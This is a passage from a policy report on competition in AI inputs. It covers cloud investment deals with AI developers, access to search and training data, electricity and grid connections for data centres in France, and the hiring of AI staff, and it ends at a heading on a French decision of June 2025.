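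Anthropic has also added partners. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest in it, and it buys computing from all three large cloud providers. In April 2026, it promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more.

Very large purchase commitments have replaced exclusive contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic can use several clouds, but they have promised their current suppliers so much money that a new one may find little business left to win. The CMA took a favourable view of committed-spend agreements, but it was considering cloud customers in general, not contracts this large, so its view does not settle whether these commitments are harmful.

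### When a stake or a contract counts as a merger

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor has "material influence" if it can significantly affect a company's commercial policy, and de facto control if it determines that policy in practice. A controlling interest normally means holding more than half of the votes. Moving from one level to the next can count as a new merger. A stake above 25 percent usually gives material influence, and the CMA may examine stakes of 15 percent or less if the investor has other ties to the company, such as a board seat or a contract the company depends on.

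The CMA began to examine Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back with Microsoft's support. In March 2025, the CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence since its first investment in 2019. It also had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, and OpenAI's dependence on Azure for computing was important evidence that it might have.

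By the time of the decision, Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply that computing. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence but not control, so there was no new merger to review. It stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

The inquiry lasted more than a year, and the companies changed a central term before it ended. The prospect of a review may have encouraged them to loosen the contract, in which case the CMA influenced the deal without using its powers. But it never examined whether the rest of the partnership harmed competition. It also can't go back and review the 2019 investment, because UK law normally gives it only four months to act after a deal becomes public.

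The CMA did not review Google's partnership with Anthropic because it found that Google had no material influence over the company. It could not review Amazon's investment in Anthropic because Anthropic's UK sales and market share were too small. Germany's Bundeskartellamt concluded in 2023 that Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI had not needed approval because OpenAI had too little business in Germany at the time.

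EU merger control applies only if the investor gains lasting "decisive influence" over the company. A contract can provide this without a majority of shares, but a supply contract rarely does unless the supplier also has a stake in the company or similar ties to it. US law covers a wider range of share purchases. It prohibits buying any part of a company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, with an exception for purely passive investments. American authorities could therefore challenge a small stake that the Commission has no power to review as a merger.

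### Lock-in and finance

Defenders of these deals argue that the investments created the main competitors to the large technology companies. The argument is convincing for the early years. OpenAI had almost no revenue when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019, and few other investors would have paid for computing on that scale. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic now have more than half of the users of AI assistants, and Google helped finance Anthropic even though it competes directly with Google's own Gemini.

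The case that the leading developers still depend on their suppliers' money is much weaker. The Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in March 2025, and financial investors led a $13 billion round for Anthropic that September. xAI grew without a large cloud company as its main backer, although few founders can raise money as easily as Elon Musk. In a shortage, however, a supplier can offer early access to chips, which a financial investor can't.

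The claim that the deals lock developers in is also weaker than it was. OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud in 2024 but has since signed contracts with several of Microsoft's competitors, which is good evidence that the exclusivity was temporary. However, the agreement that ended Microsoft's last right over OpenAI's computing contracts also committed OpenAI to $250 billion in purchases, so OpenAI may have had to agree to spend heavily to gain that freedom.

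A stake also changes the investor's incentives. In the earlier invented example, a cloud company earned 20 by supplying a rival with computing for one user and 50 by winning that user, so the break-even share for a refusal was 40 percent. If the cloud company owned 27 percent of the rival, it would also receive about 8 of the 30 that the rival earned on each user, and the break-even share would rise to about 56 percent. The investment makes a refusal less likely, but it also weakens ordinary competition, because winning a user from the rival would add only about 22 to the cloud company's profit instead of 30.

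Small developers may be in a worse position than OpenAI or Anthropic. A cloud company often gives them free credits, and they build their software around its services before they have any bargaining power. The CMA did not find that credits were harming competition between clouds, but it warned that they could if they grew. For a start-up, the credits may be worth the later cost of switching. To judge the larger deals, an authority could ask what other offers the developer had and how much more it would have paid for computing if it had refused the investment.

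## Training data and user data

Unlike a chip, the same text can be used to train any number of developers' models at once. When a developer lacks data, it is usually because another company has the data and won't share it, or because the law doesn't allow the developer to copy it. In principle, an authority could give the developer access, and the owner would lose only its lead over rivals.

AI companies train models on data, and they also let finished models look data up, for example by searching the web for today's news before answering. A company can have enough data for one purpose and too little for the other.

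### Five kinds of data

| Kind of data | Can several firms use it at once? | Can a rival find a substitute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public web text | Yes, unless the site blocks some of them | Usually, because few single sites matter much |
| Licensed archives | Yes, unless the licence is exclusive | Often for general text, rarely for a specialised archive |
| Content on a firm's own service, such as YouTube videos | Yes, but the firm can forbid it | Only in part |
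| User interactions, such as searches and clicks | Yes, but the firm can keep them secret | Only by attracting users of its own |
| Data generated by models | Yes, but the model's owner may forbid it | Yes, with another good model and enough computing power |

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away a huge archive of these copies. A filtered version of that archive supplied about 60 percent of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

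Access has become less equal since then. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. A newspaper can block OpenAI's training crawler without losing visitors from search. But Google's main crawler collects pages for both its search results and the AI answers above them, so a newspaper that blocks it loses its place in the search engine most of its readers use. Google can therefore collect pages that its rivals have to pay for or do without.

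Google also owns YouTube. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, people who upload videos there must let Google use them to train AI models, among other purposes, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on them. Rivals can license video elsewhere, but hardly on the same scale.

OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders in text models without owning a search engine or a video platform, which is strong evidence that a developer of text models needs neither. Their success is much weaker evidence about models that generate video. OpenAI also now has interaction data from ChatGPT's billion monthly users, which the next start-up will lack.

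### Rare searches and the US remedy

User interactions matter most in search. If people who type a phrase keep skipping the first result and clicking the third, the search engine can move the third result up. Suppose an engine needs data from 100 searches for a phrase to rank its results well, and the phrase makes up one in ten million searches. An engine with 900 million searches a day collects that data in about a day, and one with 100 million takes ten days, so the smaller engine is hardly worse off. For a phrase a thousand times rarer, the larger engine takes about three years and the smaller one about 27.

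In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in a US case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Evidence in the case showed that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals together. A comparison of 3.7 million different phrases typed into Google or Microsoft's Bing found that 93 percent had appeared only on Google. Language models reduce Google's advantage somewhat because they can work out what an unusual question means without click data, but they are less help in telling which of ten similar pages people found useful.

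Google had paid Apple, Samsung and others to make it their exclusive default search engine. Judge Mehta reasoned that these contracts had kept users, and therefore data, away from rivals. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share parts of its search index and interaction data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let the company keep paying for default placement as long as the contracts weren't exclusive.

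Both sides have appealed. US enforcers want the higher court to keep the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the finding overturned and argues that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

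Google and the enforcers also disagree about how to carry out the existing order. Google told the trial court that the enforcers' demands go beyond what the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. If Google gets the monopoly finding overturned, its duty to share data will also end.

### The EU's order to share search data

The EU's data-sharing duty applies without proof of an abuse. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Google to give other search engines anonymised data on what people search for, view and click. Google offered a dataset, but hardly anyone bought it.

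According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), Google included a query in the search data it sold only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed the identical text within 13 months. That removed at least 90 percent of unique queries, so buyers mostly got common searches that a small engine can already handle. Google also released the data quarterly, with a delay of one quarter.

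On 16 July 2026, the Commission set out in detail what Google must share from January 2027.

| | Google's own approach | The Commission's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare queries | Removed unless 30 users typed the same text | Kept unless they contain rare terms or are unusually long |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as technically feasible, but at least seven days |
| Location | Country | Regions about the size of a French department |
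| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| AI chatbots | Not eligible | Eligible if they offer web search |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Google's extra costs plus a limited return |

A chatbot company may use the data to improve its search function but not to train a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The order can therefore help a chatbot find the right web page, but it does little for a developer that is short of training text.

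### Privacy and the usefulness of the data

The rare searches that would most help a rival are also the most likely to identify someone. Google's method counts the people who typed the same words, while the Commission's counts the people who share a location, device type and language, and requires at least 1,000 of them. The Commission's method separately deletes queries that contain full names, passwords, street addresses and other rare terms.

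If one person in Lyon searches for how to mend wooden shutters after a storm, in wording nobody else has used, Google's method deletes the query. The Commission's method keeps it because the words are common and far more than 1,000 people around Lyon search in French on a phone.

A string of common words can still be unique, and a unique query might help identify a person. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*, a legal commentary, identifies this as a remaining weakness but finds the order much safer than the draft of April 2026. The draft required groups of only 50 users and included the exact time of each search. The final order links at most three searches by the same person. Longer sequences can reveal who someone is, as happened in 2006, when journalists identified people from supposedly anonymous search logs that the internet company AOL had released.

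The order also relies on contracts. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other datasets, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before they receive any data and every year afterwards. Talus (2026), writing as chair of the European Data Protection Board, accepted that contracts could address the risk remaining after the technical steps, provided the overall risk was insignificant in practice. Talus added that chatbots could create new ways to reuse the data and identify people. The final order requires a check before release that a chatbot's model doesn't reproduce the shared data.

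Google appealed in September 2026. It said the order would make it share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). The term "search history" is misleading, since the dataset contains no account details and no chain of more than three searches. The complaint about anonymisation is more serious. Lawyers disagree about whether the Digital Markets Act requires the same standard of anonymity as the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, and the EU courts may have to decide.

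The UK has also tried an approach that raises fewer privacy problems because each user agrees to share their data. The CMA now requires Google to let users transfer their own search data to another service. But a rival gets data only from people who make the effort to transfer it, so it will probably get few of the rare searches it lacks.

### The incentive to collect data, and copyright

A company may collect less data if it has to share it. This objection to mandatory sharing is weak for search logs, because they are a by-product of Google's ad-funded search engine and Google needs them to run it. The objection is much stronger for a company that pays doctors to write and check medical answers. That company would have little reason to keep paying if rivals could get the answers for only the cost of copying them.

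The Commission's pricing rule creates a different incentive problem. Wolters Kluwer argues that Google will earn almost nothing from the data and so has every reason to delay access or make the data less useful. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, the search engine DuckDuckGo has asked who will check the cost and filter figures that Google reports itself. These are good reasons to audit Google too, but weaker reasons to raise the price. A higher price would change Google's incentive only if it covered the advertising revenue Google expects to lose to better rivals, and few small search engines could pay that much.

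The smallest search engines can't apply, because an applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also either have operated there for two years or be a newer company with more than €50 million in capital.

Copyright is a minor obstacle to sharing search logs, which mostly record what users did, but a major obstacle to sharing YouTube videos. Google doesn't own most of the videos, so an authority can't simply order it to hand them to rivals for training. The authority could instead order Google to stop banning rivals from training on YouTube and to let each creator decide which companies may train on a video. That would end Google's privileged access, although every developer, including Google, might then have less video to use.

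### Publishers that depend on Google's traffic

French publishers were already in dispute with Google before it had an AI assistant. A 2019 law gave publishers a "related right", similar to copyright, over the online reuse of their articles. In June 2022, the Autorité de la concurrence made binding Google's commitments to negotiate payment in good faith. In March 2024, it fined Google €250 million for breaking some of them, its fourth decision in the case in four years, according to the Autorité's *Related rights*.

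Part of that decision concerned Bard, the assistant Google later renamed Gemini. As CAIDP's *French Competition Authority Fines Google €250M for Breaching Commitments* recounts, Google had trained the underlying model on press content without notifying the publishers. Until September 2023, publishers also could not keep their articles out of Bard without affecting how those articles appeared in Google's other services.

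The Autorité did not decide whether the related right covers AI training. Its narrower objection was that publishers couldn't negotiate a fair price without knowing how Google used their work. Google agreed not to contest the facts, according to Reuters' *French competition watchdog hits Google with 250 million euro fine* (2024). The decision is therefore a weaker precedent on AI than the size of the fine suggests.

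The European Commission's inquiry, opened on 9 December 2025, is broader because it concerns whether Google has abused a dominant position. The Commission suspects that Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators and gives itself access to content that rival developers can't get. For publishers, the dispute is about AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results) and AI Mode (a search page that works like a chatbot). If a publisher can refuse the terms only by leaving Google Search, its consent is poor evidence that they are fair. The inquiry has no deadline and was still open at the end of October 2026.

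In June 2026, the CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features. The CMA called this a world first and expected it to strengthen publishers in negotiations. The same day, Google announced a worldwide opt-out that does not affect ordinary search rankings. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out.

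Many publishers may not opt out of Google's AI summaries, even if they dislike them. Suppose a newspaper gets 1,000 visits a day from Google and AI summaries reduce that to 700. If only that newspaper opts out, Google still writes summaries from other papers' articles, but they no longer link to the newspaper, and its visits fall to 650. If every paper opts out, Google has little to summarise and each paper gets its 1,000 visits back. Each paper may therefore stay in, although all would prefer to opt out together. But agreeing to do so could break the ban on agreements between rivals. The French law partly addresses this by letting publishers negotiate through a collective body.

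In an interim order of 8 October 2026, Turkey's competition board gave news publishers the right to opt out of Google's AI Overviews, to be treated equally, and to receive terms that reflect the value of their content, according to Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*.

Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026. In August, a press association asked the Autorité to make Google negotiate payment for its AI answers. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the association relied on a July decision requiring Meta to draw up a payment plan and resume talks with the media. The Autorité may not be free to act, because national authorities can no longer apply EU competition rules to conduct once the Commission opens a case on it. It could still enforce Google's 2022 commitments if they cover AI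 answers.

Five other French groups complained to the Commission in October. Their public statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*), so outsiders can't yet judge how many visits the groups have lost to the summaries.

### Licences and who can afford them

Some content owners have sold licences to AI companies. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to its own newspaper, the *Wall Street Journal*. Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year.

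Such prices favour large developers even when the licence isn't exclusive. A $50 million licence costs 50 cents per user for an assistant with 100 million users, and $50 per user for one with a million. Owners could avoid this by charging according to the developer's revenue.

Exclusive licences are a bigger worry, but buyers will rarely find them worth the price. If an archive can sell ordinary licences to five developers for $10 million each, a developer that wants exclusive access has to pay more than $50 million, so shutting out the other four must be worth more than $40 million to it. That is unlikely for a general news archive, because the other four can license another newspaper. An exclusive licence is more plausible for the only large collection of scans of a rare disease.

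A non-exclusive licence can also have some of the effects of an exclusive one. In the summer of 2024, Reddit blocked crawlers whose owners hadn't accepted its terms, and for a time Google was the only major search engine to show Reddit's newest posts. Reddit denied that the block had anything to do with its deal with Google.

Copyright law differs across the G7, so developers need licences more in some countries than in others. Japan allows most AI training without permission, and the EU allows it unless the copyright owner has reserved the right. In the United States, a judge ruled in 2025 that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, which would probably have bankrupted a small start-up. Stronger rights for publishers can therefore protect them from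 Google but also make it harder for new developers to compete with it.

### Data generated by models

Developers can avoid some of these costs by having one model write training data for another. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, to teach smaller models to reason. The method works best where a program can check the answers. For example, a developer can generate a million solutions to programming problems, run them all, and keep only those that work.

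Without such checks, errors can build up. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained each new model on text from the previous one and found that rare content disappeared first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models did not collapse if developers added generated data to the original human data instead of replacing it. Developers therefore still need human data, but generated data can help them do more with a limited supply.

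Generated data weakens the competition concern most in mathematics and programming. It can't show which links people clicked or supply last night's election result, so it does little to reduce the advantage Google gets from its search logs or developers' need for current news. It can also make developers dependent on the owners of the best models, which tend to generate the best data, and those owners often forbid rivals to train on it. A developer that uses its own model instead needs computing power to generate the data.

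## Electricity and grid connections

Computing power depends on electricity, which large data centres usually draw from the public grid. A conventional data centre has a capacity of 10 to 25 megawatts (MW). One designed for AI can exceed 100 MW and use as much electricity in a year as 100,000 homes, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Competition issues surrounding the energy and environmental impact of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The largest planned sites need 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

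Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, each a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, still only about 3 percent of the world's electricity. The shortages are local, because data centres cluster near cities and internet cables. They use more than 20 percent of Ireland's electricity, and the country has had to limit new ones.

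### The wait for a connection

A large data centre needs a substation and high-voltage lines nearby, and the grid operator may have to strengthen other lines before it can supply the site. The Autorité de la concurrence found that a connection in France takes five to seven years on average. *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* (Loupia, 2026) reports that it can take nine years in the most crowded parts of the Paris region, longer than getting the permits and building the site. *Les data centers, révélateurs des tensions du numérique* (Sia Partners, 2026) cites Amazon's figures for Europe, which are up to seven years for a connection and about two for construction.

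A company can avoid the queue by building elsewhere. This works better for training, which can happen far from users, than for answering their questions quickly. Some US developers plan to burn gas on site instead. The IEA calculates that they would need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and gas turbines are scarce too.

Most AI developers never apply for a grid connection, because they rent their computing power. For them, a shortage of electricity means fewer chips to rent and higher prices. The shortage also protects cloud companies that already have connected sites from new competitors, which may have to wait years for a connection.

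### What cheaper electricity is worth

A one-gigawatt site running at 80 percent of capacity uses about 7 TWh a year (1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8). At that level of use, a company that pays €10 less per megawatt-hour than another saves about €70 million a year.

The chips cost far more than the electricity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. The $35 billion is roughly €30 billion, or €6 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. The whole electricity bill, at an assumed €60 per megawatt-hour, would be €420 million a year. A price cut of a little over 1 percent on Nvidia's products would be worth as much as the €70 million saving.

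Electricity prices matter more to a company that rents out space and lets its tenants bring their own chips. French operators put electricity at 30 to 50 percent of a data centre's operating costs, which don't include buying the chips. If the share is 40 percent and the price rises from €60 to €70, operating costs go up by nearly 7 percent. SoftBank may be planning this kind of business in France, where it has committed up to €75 billion to 5 GW of data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*). At most €15 billion per gigawatt, that budget probably excludes most of the chips.

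An early connection can be worth more than cheap electricity to either kind of company. If a one-gigawatt site would earn €1 billion a year in profit, a one-year delay costs as much as paying an extra €10 per megawatt-hour for 14 years.

### France's surplus and its data-centre plans

France produces more electricity than it uses, and more than 95 percent of its output in 2025 was nuclear or renewable, according to *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026) by The Shift Project, a French think tank that works on decarbonising the economy. The think tank warns that a yearly surplus does not guarantee a connection in a particular place or enough power at every moment. In its *Bilan prévisionnel 2025* (2025), the national grid operator, RTE, described it as a paradox that consumption has stagnated while a very large number of projects have secured access to the grid.

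Data-centre projects had reserved 5 GW of grid capacity at the end of 2024, 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to Shift Project figures in Breizh-info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). French companies held only 9 percent of this capacity. SoftBank's 5 GW plan equals almost a quarter of the total.

Reserved capacity is a poor guide to future consumption. Baldassin, Urvoy-Keller and Lopez Pacheco (2026) cite estimates from France's environment agency that the country's 350 or so data centres have 2.6 GW of installed capacity and use 8.26 TWh a year. On average, they therefore draw about 36 percent of capacity. If companies built all 21 GW, the sites would use about 67 TWh a year at that rate, or 147 TWh at 80 percent of capacity.

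Forecasts of data centres' electricity use differ just as widely. RTE expected them to use 19 to 28 TWh in 2035, while The Shift Project's high scenario reaches 80 TWh. RTE's forecast may be too low because it predates most of the reservations. The Shift Project's high scenario is probably too high because it assumes that companies carry out most of the projects that now have grid access, and developers often abandon or delay such projects. In that scenario, data centres would use twice as much electricity in 2035 as all of France's electrified transport. The Shift Project thinks the surplus could disappear by then.

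The pressure is greatest around Paris. The regional planning institute expects the region's data centres to need 6.5 to 8 GW by 2040 (Raby, 2026, *Les data centers pourraient mobiliser l’équivalent de huit réacteurs nucléaires en Île-de-France*). Paris had 683 MW of data centre capacity at the end of 2024.

### Blocking rivals in the queue

In December 2025 the Autorité published its study of competition and AI's energy use, a follow-up to its 2024 opinion on generative AI. Several operators had told the Autorité they feared that the largest companies would keep power from competitors by reserving more than they needed, but the study reports no proven case of this.

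Where the grid operator serves applicants in order of arrival, a company that reserves more capacity than it uses can leave too little for a rival. Suppose a substation has room for 500 MW, and a large cloud company reserves 400 MW but will use only 150 MW for the first five years. A rival that needs 200 MW can get only 100 MW, although the cloud company leaves 250 MW unused.

The cloud company may just be planning for growth. The IEA says that operators fill data centres with servers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need. The unused 250 MW would be stronger evidence of foreclosure if the company kept reserving more capacity in areas where rivals wanted to build.

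Other applicants may never intend to build. "Phantom" projects can clog RTE's queue, according to Loupia, and speculators can hope to sell their places in it. France Industrie's *Consultation publique RTE sur la Refonte du Raccordement des clients* (2026), an industry lobby's reply to an RTE consultation, calls for a ban on selling connection contracts at a profit. Manufacturers that want to replace gas with electricity also need the capacity.

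Since 2023 France has required applicants to show that they control the land, and grid operators can reduce a reservation that a customer doesn't fully use. RTE has also consulted on serving the first project that is ready instead of the first to apply. The electricity industry's association, UFE (2026), supports moving away from "first come, first served" if the new criteria are objective and the authorities check them. The change would hurt speculators, but it could favour large companies, which can pay for land, permits and equipment sooner.

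Very large sites can get power sooner through a temporary connection while they wait for their final one. CRE, France's energy regulator, accepted temporary connections of up to 240 MW for three to five years in its *Délibération n°2026-55* (2026). The Autorité recommended checking whether the connection reforms give data centres effective access, and finding further solutions if they don't.

### Long contracts for nuclear electricity

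Until the end of 2025, EDF, the state-owned company that runs France's nuclear plants, had to sell some of its nuclear output to competing suppliers at a regulated price. That obligation has ended, and the state now taxes EDF's nuclear revenue above a threshold and uses the money to lower customers' bills. A decree of 4 February 2026 sets out the details, according to CRE's *L'énergie du droit*. EDF can also sell shares of its output directly to large customers under long-term contracts.

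The data-centre company Data4 signed the first such contract in its sector in September 2025. For 12 years it will receive the output of 40 MW of EDF's nuclear capacity, about 230 gigawatt-hours a year, and share the costs and risks of producing it.

That is less than 0.1 percent of France's nuclear output, so Data4's contract can't keep anyone else from buying nuclear electricity. Much larger contracts could, because a one-gigawatt site needs about 30 times as much electricity, and 17 such sites would use about a third of the country's nuclear output.

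The effect on other buyers also depends on whether a contract adds supply. Microsoft's 2024 agreement to buy the output of a closed US reactor will return about 850 MW to service. Data4's contract covers plants already running, so it only changes who gets their electricity and on what terms. Long contracts for existing plants are therefore the greater concern for competition, although they give buyers predictable costs and EDF a steadier income.

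EDF's contracts could harm smaller data-centre companies if EDF offered good terms only to the largest, and competing electricity suppliers if EDF bound most large industrial customers for a decade. The Autorité and CRE have both warned that the contracts must not lead to discrimination, refusals to supply or foreclosure.

EDF also owns land that data-centre companies want. It is setting up a unit to offer them former fossil-fuel power station sites, according to La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026). Such sites often already have high-voltage lines. If EDF offered the sites only to companies that also bought its electricity, competing suppliers could lose those customers whatever price they charged. There is no sign that EDF has done this.

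### Better terms for the largest buyers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have about 58 percent of the world's capacity in very large data centres, which gives them more bargaining power with electricity suppliers than small operators have. Part of the discount they get may reflect lower supply costs. If one large site costs a supplier €1 less per megawatt-hour to serve than 20 small ones, a €1 discount is easy to justify, but a €10 discount needs another explanation, such as a longer commitment.

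The French state also favours large sites. In 2025 it created a fast-track procedure for sites that need 400 MW to 1 GW, with a connection in three to four years. RTE set aside 3.1 GW at four sites for nine months at the state's request. A company that wants to build a 50 MW data centre can't use the procedure, though it might rent space in a larger data centre. The threshold has a technical basis, because these sites are close to France's highest-voltage lines and can draw a lot of power quickly. But the procedure gives large builders a lead of one to four years. The Autorité de la concurrence concluded that suitable land and energy, nuclear electricity in particular, must not in practice go only to the biggest operators.

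### Claims about efficiency

Small developers can compete by offering models that use less energy, but only if customers can trust the energy figures. Mistral, for example, found a hundredfold difference in environmental impact between its largest and smallest models, and the smallest still handles simple queries well.

Even an accurate figure for the median prompt can mislead readers about total energy use. Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt in its Gemini app fell by a factor of 33 in a year. But tasks such as making videos or running agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer, according to the IEA. If one task in a hundred used 1,000 times as much energy as each of the others, it would account for 91 percent of the total and leave the median unchanged.

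The Autorité de la concurrence warned that false claims could win a company customers it doesn't deserve. It also objected to competitors agreeing to withhold their figures and to a dominant company refusing to provide them. It recommended that standards use sound scientific methods and independent checks, and warned against relying on data only some companies have. It asked public authorities to take care with environmental criteria when buying AI services or granting data centres a reduced tax on electricity.

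In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers supported only voluntary sharing of knowledge about measuring and improving energy efficiency. Companies with poor efficiency have the least reason to take part. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reports that the subject was a key sticking point with the United States. The French digital minister, Anne Le Henanff, called it progress that Washington had accepted the need to discuss it at all.

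### Grid planning or competition law

Scarce power may be a problem of grid investment and planning rather than competition. Projects of all kinds with a combined capacity of more than 2,500 GW are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 GW of them in the near term. A competition case could not free up that capacity. According to *Les réseaux peuvent-ils absorber les centres de données de l’IA ?* (Saillofest, 2026), planned data centres in Denmark and Finland far exceed the peak load the grids can carry. Many would therefore have to wait even if no company behaved anticompetitively.

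The way France organises its grid also supports the planning view. RTE has a monopoly on high-voltage transmission but must treat users equally, and data-centre companies may not own or run the public network, as Slaughter and May's *Securing Network Access* explains. Unlike a cloud company that sells computing power to rival AI developers, RTE doesn't gain customers when it refuses a connection.

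Competition law can still reach some of the conduct of companies that use the grid or sell electricity:

| Problem | What competition law can do | Who else can act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little grid capacity | Nothing directly | RTE and CRE, through the ten-year grid plan |
| A company reserves power to block rivals | Stop it if the company is dominant or has an agreement with others | Grid operators, by taking back unused capacity |
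| EDF gives similar customers unequal terms | Stop it if EDF is dominant and the terms harm competition | CRE, as energy regulator |
| The state favours very large sites | Little beyond advice | The government, or the European Commission if the help is unlawful state aid |
| A company misstates its energy use | Stop it if the company is dominant or has an agreement with others | The DGCCRF, under consumer law |

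Connection rules are a better remedy for phantom projects than competition law, because a speculator with no data centres is unlikely to be dominant in any market. The case for involving a competition authority is strongest for EDF, because more grid capacity would not stop the company from favouring some customers over others.

The Autorité described the risks of saturated grids and tight supply as hypothetical in France, partly because of the measures against excessive reservations. Reservations have now grown by about half in a year, so that judgement should be reconsidered. The growth could come from real demand, which would require more grid capacity, or from companies holding reservations they don't need, which the measures should have prevented.

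## Skilled staff and the deals made to hire them

Unlike the other AI inputs, the researchers and engineers who design chips and train models can resign and join a rival. They take knowledge with them, such as which training methods failed. Trade secret law stops them from taking their old employer's code or files, but not from using their general skill and experience.

Some of today's AI companies exist because people were free to leave older ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's TPU, founded the chip company Groq in 2016.

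A high chip price may mean that the seller has market power, while high pay for an engineer probably means that several employers are competing for that person. An authority would have more reason to worry about low pay and few job moves. High pay does make it harder for a start-up to hire, but a company doesn't break competition law just by offering more.

### Pay and job moves

In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people could expect such sums. Both executives had a stake in how the offers were perceived, and offers to a few top recruits don't show what most engineers earn.

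Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the company granted its employees shares worth $9.4 billion in the year to January 2026, up from $5.3 billion two years earlier. Employees also received shares from earlier grants, worth $22.2 billion when they received them but only about $5.7 billion when Nvidia promised them. About three quarters of the $22.2 billion came from the rising share price, so that figure is poor evidence of how hard other employers were bidding.

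Share awards also make employees harder to hire away. Nvidia usually hands over the shares in stages over four years, and employees who leave lose those they haven't yet received. In January 2026, Nvidia's employees were still waiting for 189 million shares, worth about $29 billion at the average price of the shares they received that year. A rival has to compensate each recruit for the shares they would lose, and few start-ups can do that in cash.

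AI staff still change employers often. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80 percent of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. If a third of new staff leave within two years, staff are not locked in, at least at the largest developers.

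### Three ways to control where people work

Employers can limit these moves by agreement, or a large company can arrange for a whole team to move at once.

| Practice | Who agrees | Effect on staff | Main legal control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No-poach agreement | Two employers | They can't move from one to the other | The ban on agreements between rivals |
| Non-compete term | An employer and an employee | The employee can't join or found a competitor for a time | Contract and employment law |
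| Hire-and-license deal | A large company and a start-up | Much of the start-up's team moves together | Merger control, where it applies |

A no-poach agreement can hold down pay even if nobody wants to move. Suppose an engineer earns €100,000 at one company but would be worth €150,000 to either that company or a rival. If the rival offered €130,000, the employer would have to match it or lose the engineer. If the two companies have agreed not to hire each other's staff, the rival makes no offer and the engineer's pay stays at €100,000.

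The best-known American case involved Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, which settled with the Justice Department in 2010 over agreements not to approach each other's employees. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit brought on behalf of about 64,000 workers.

### The French decision of June 2025

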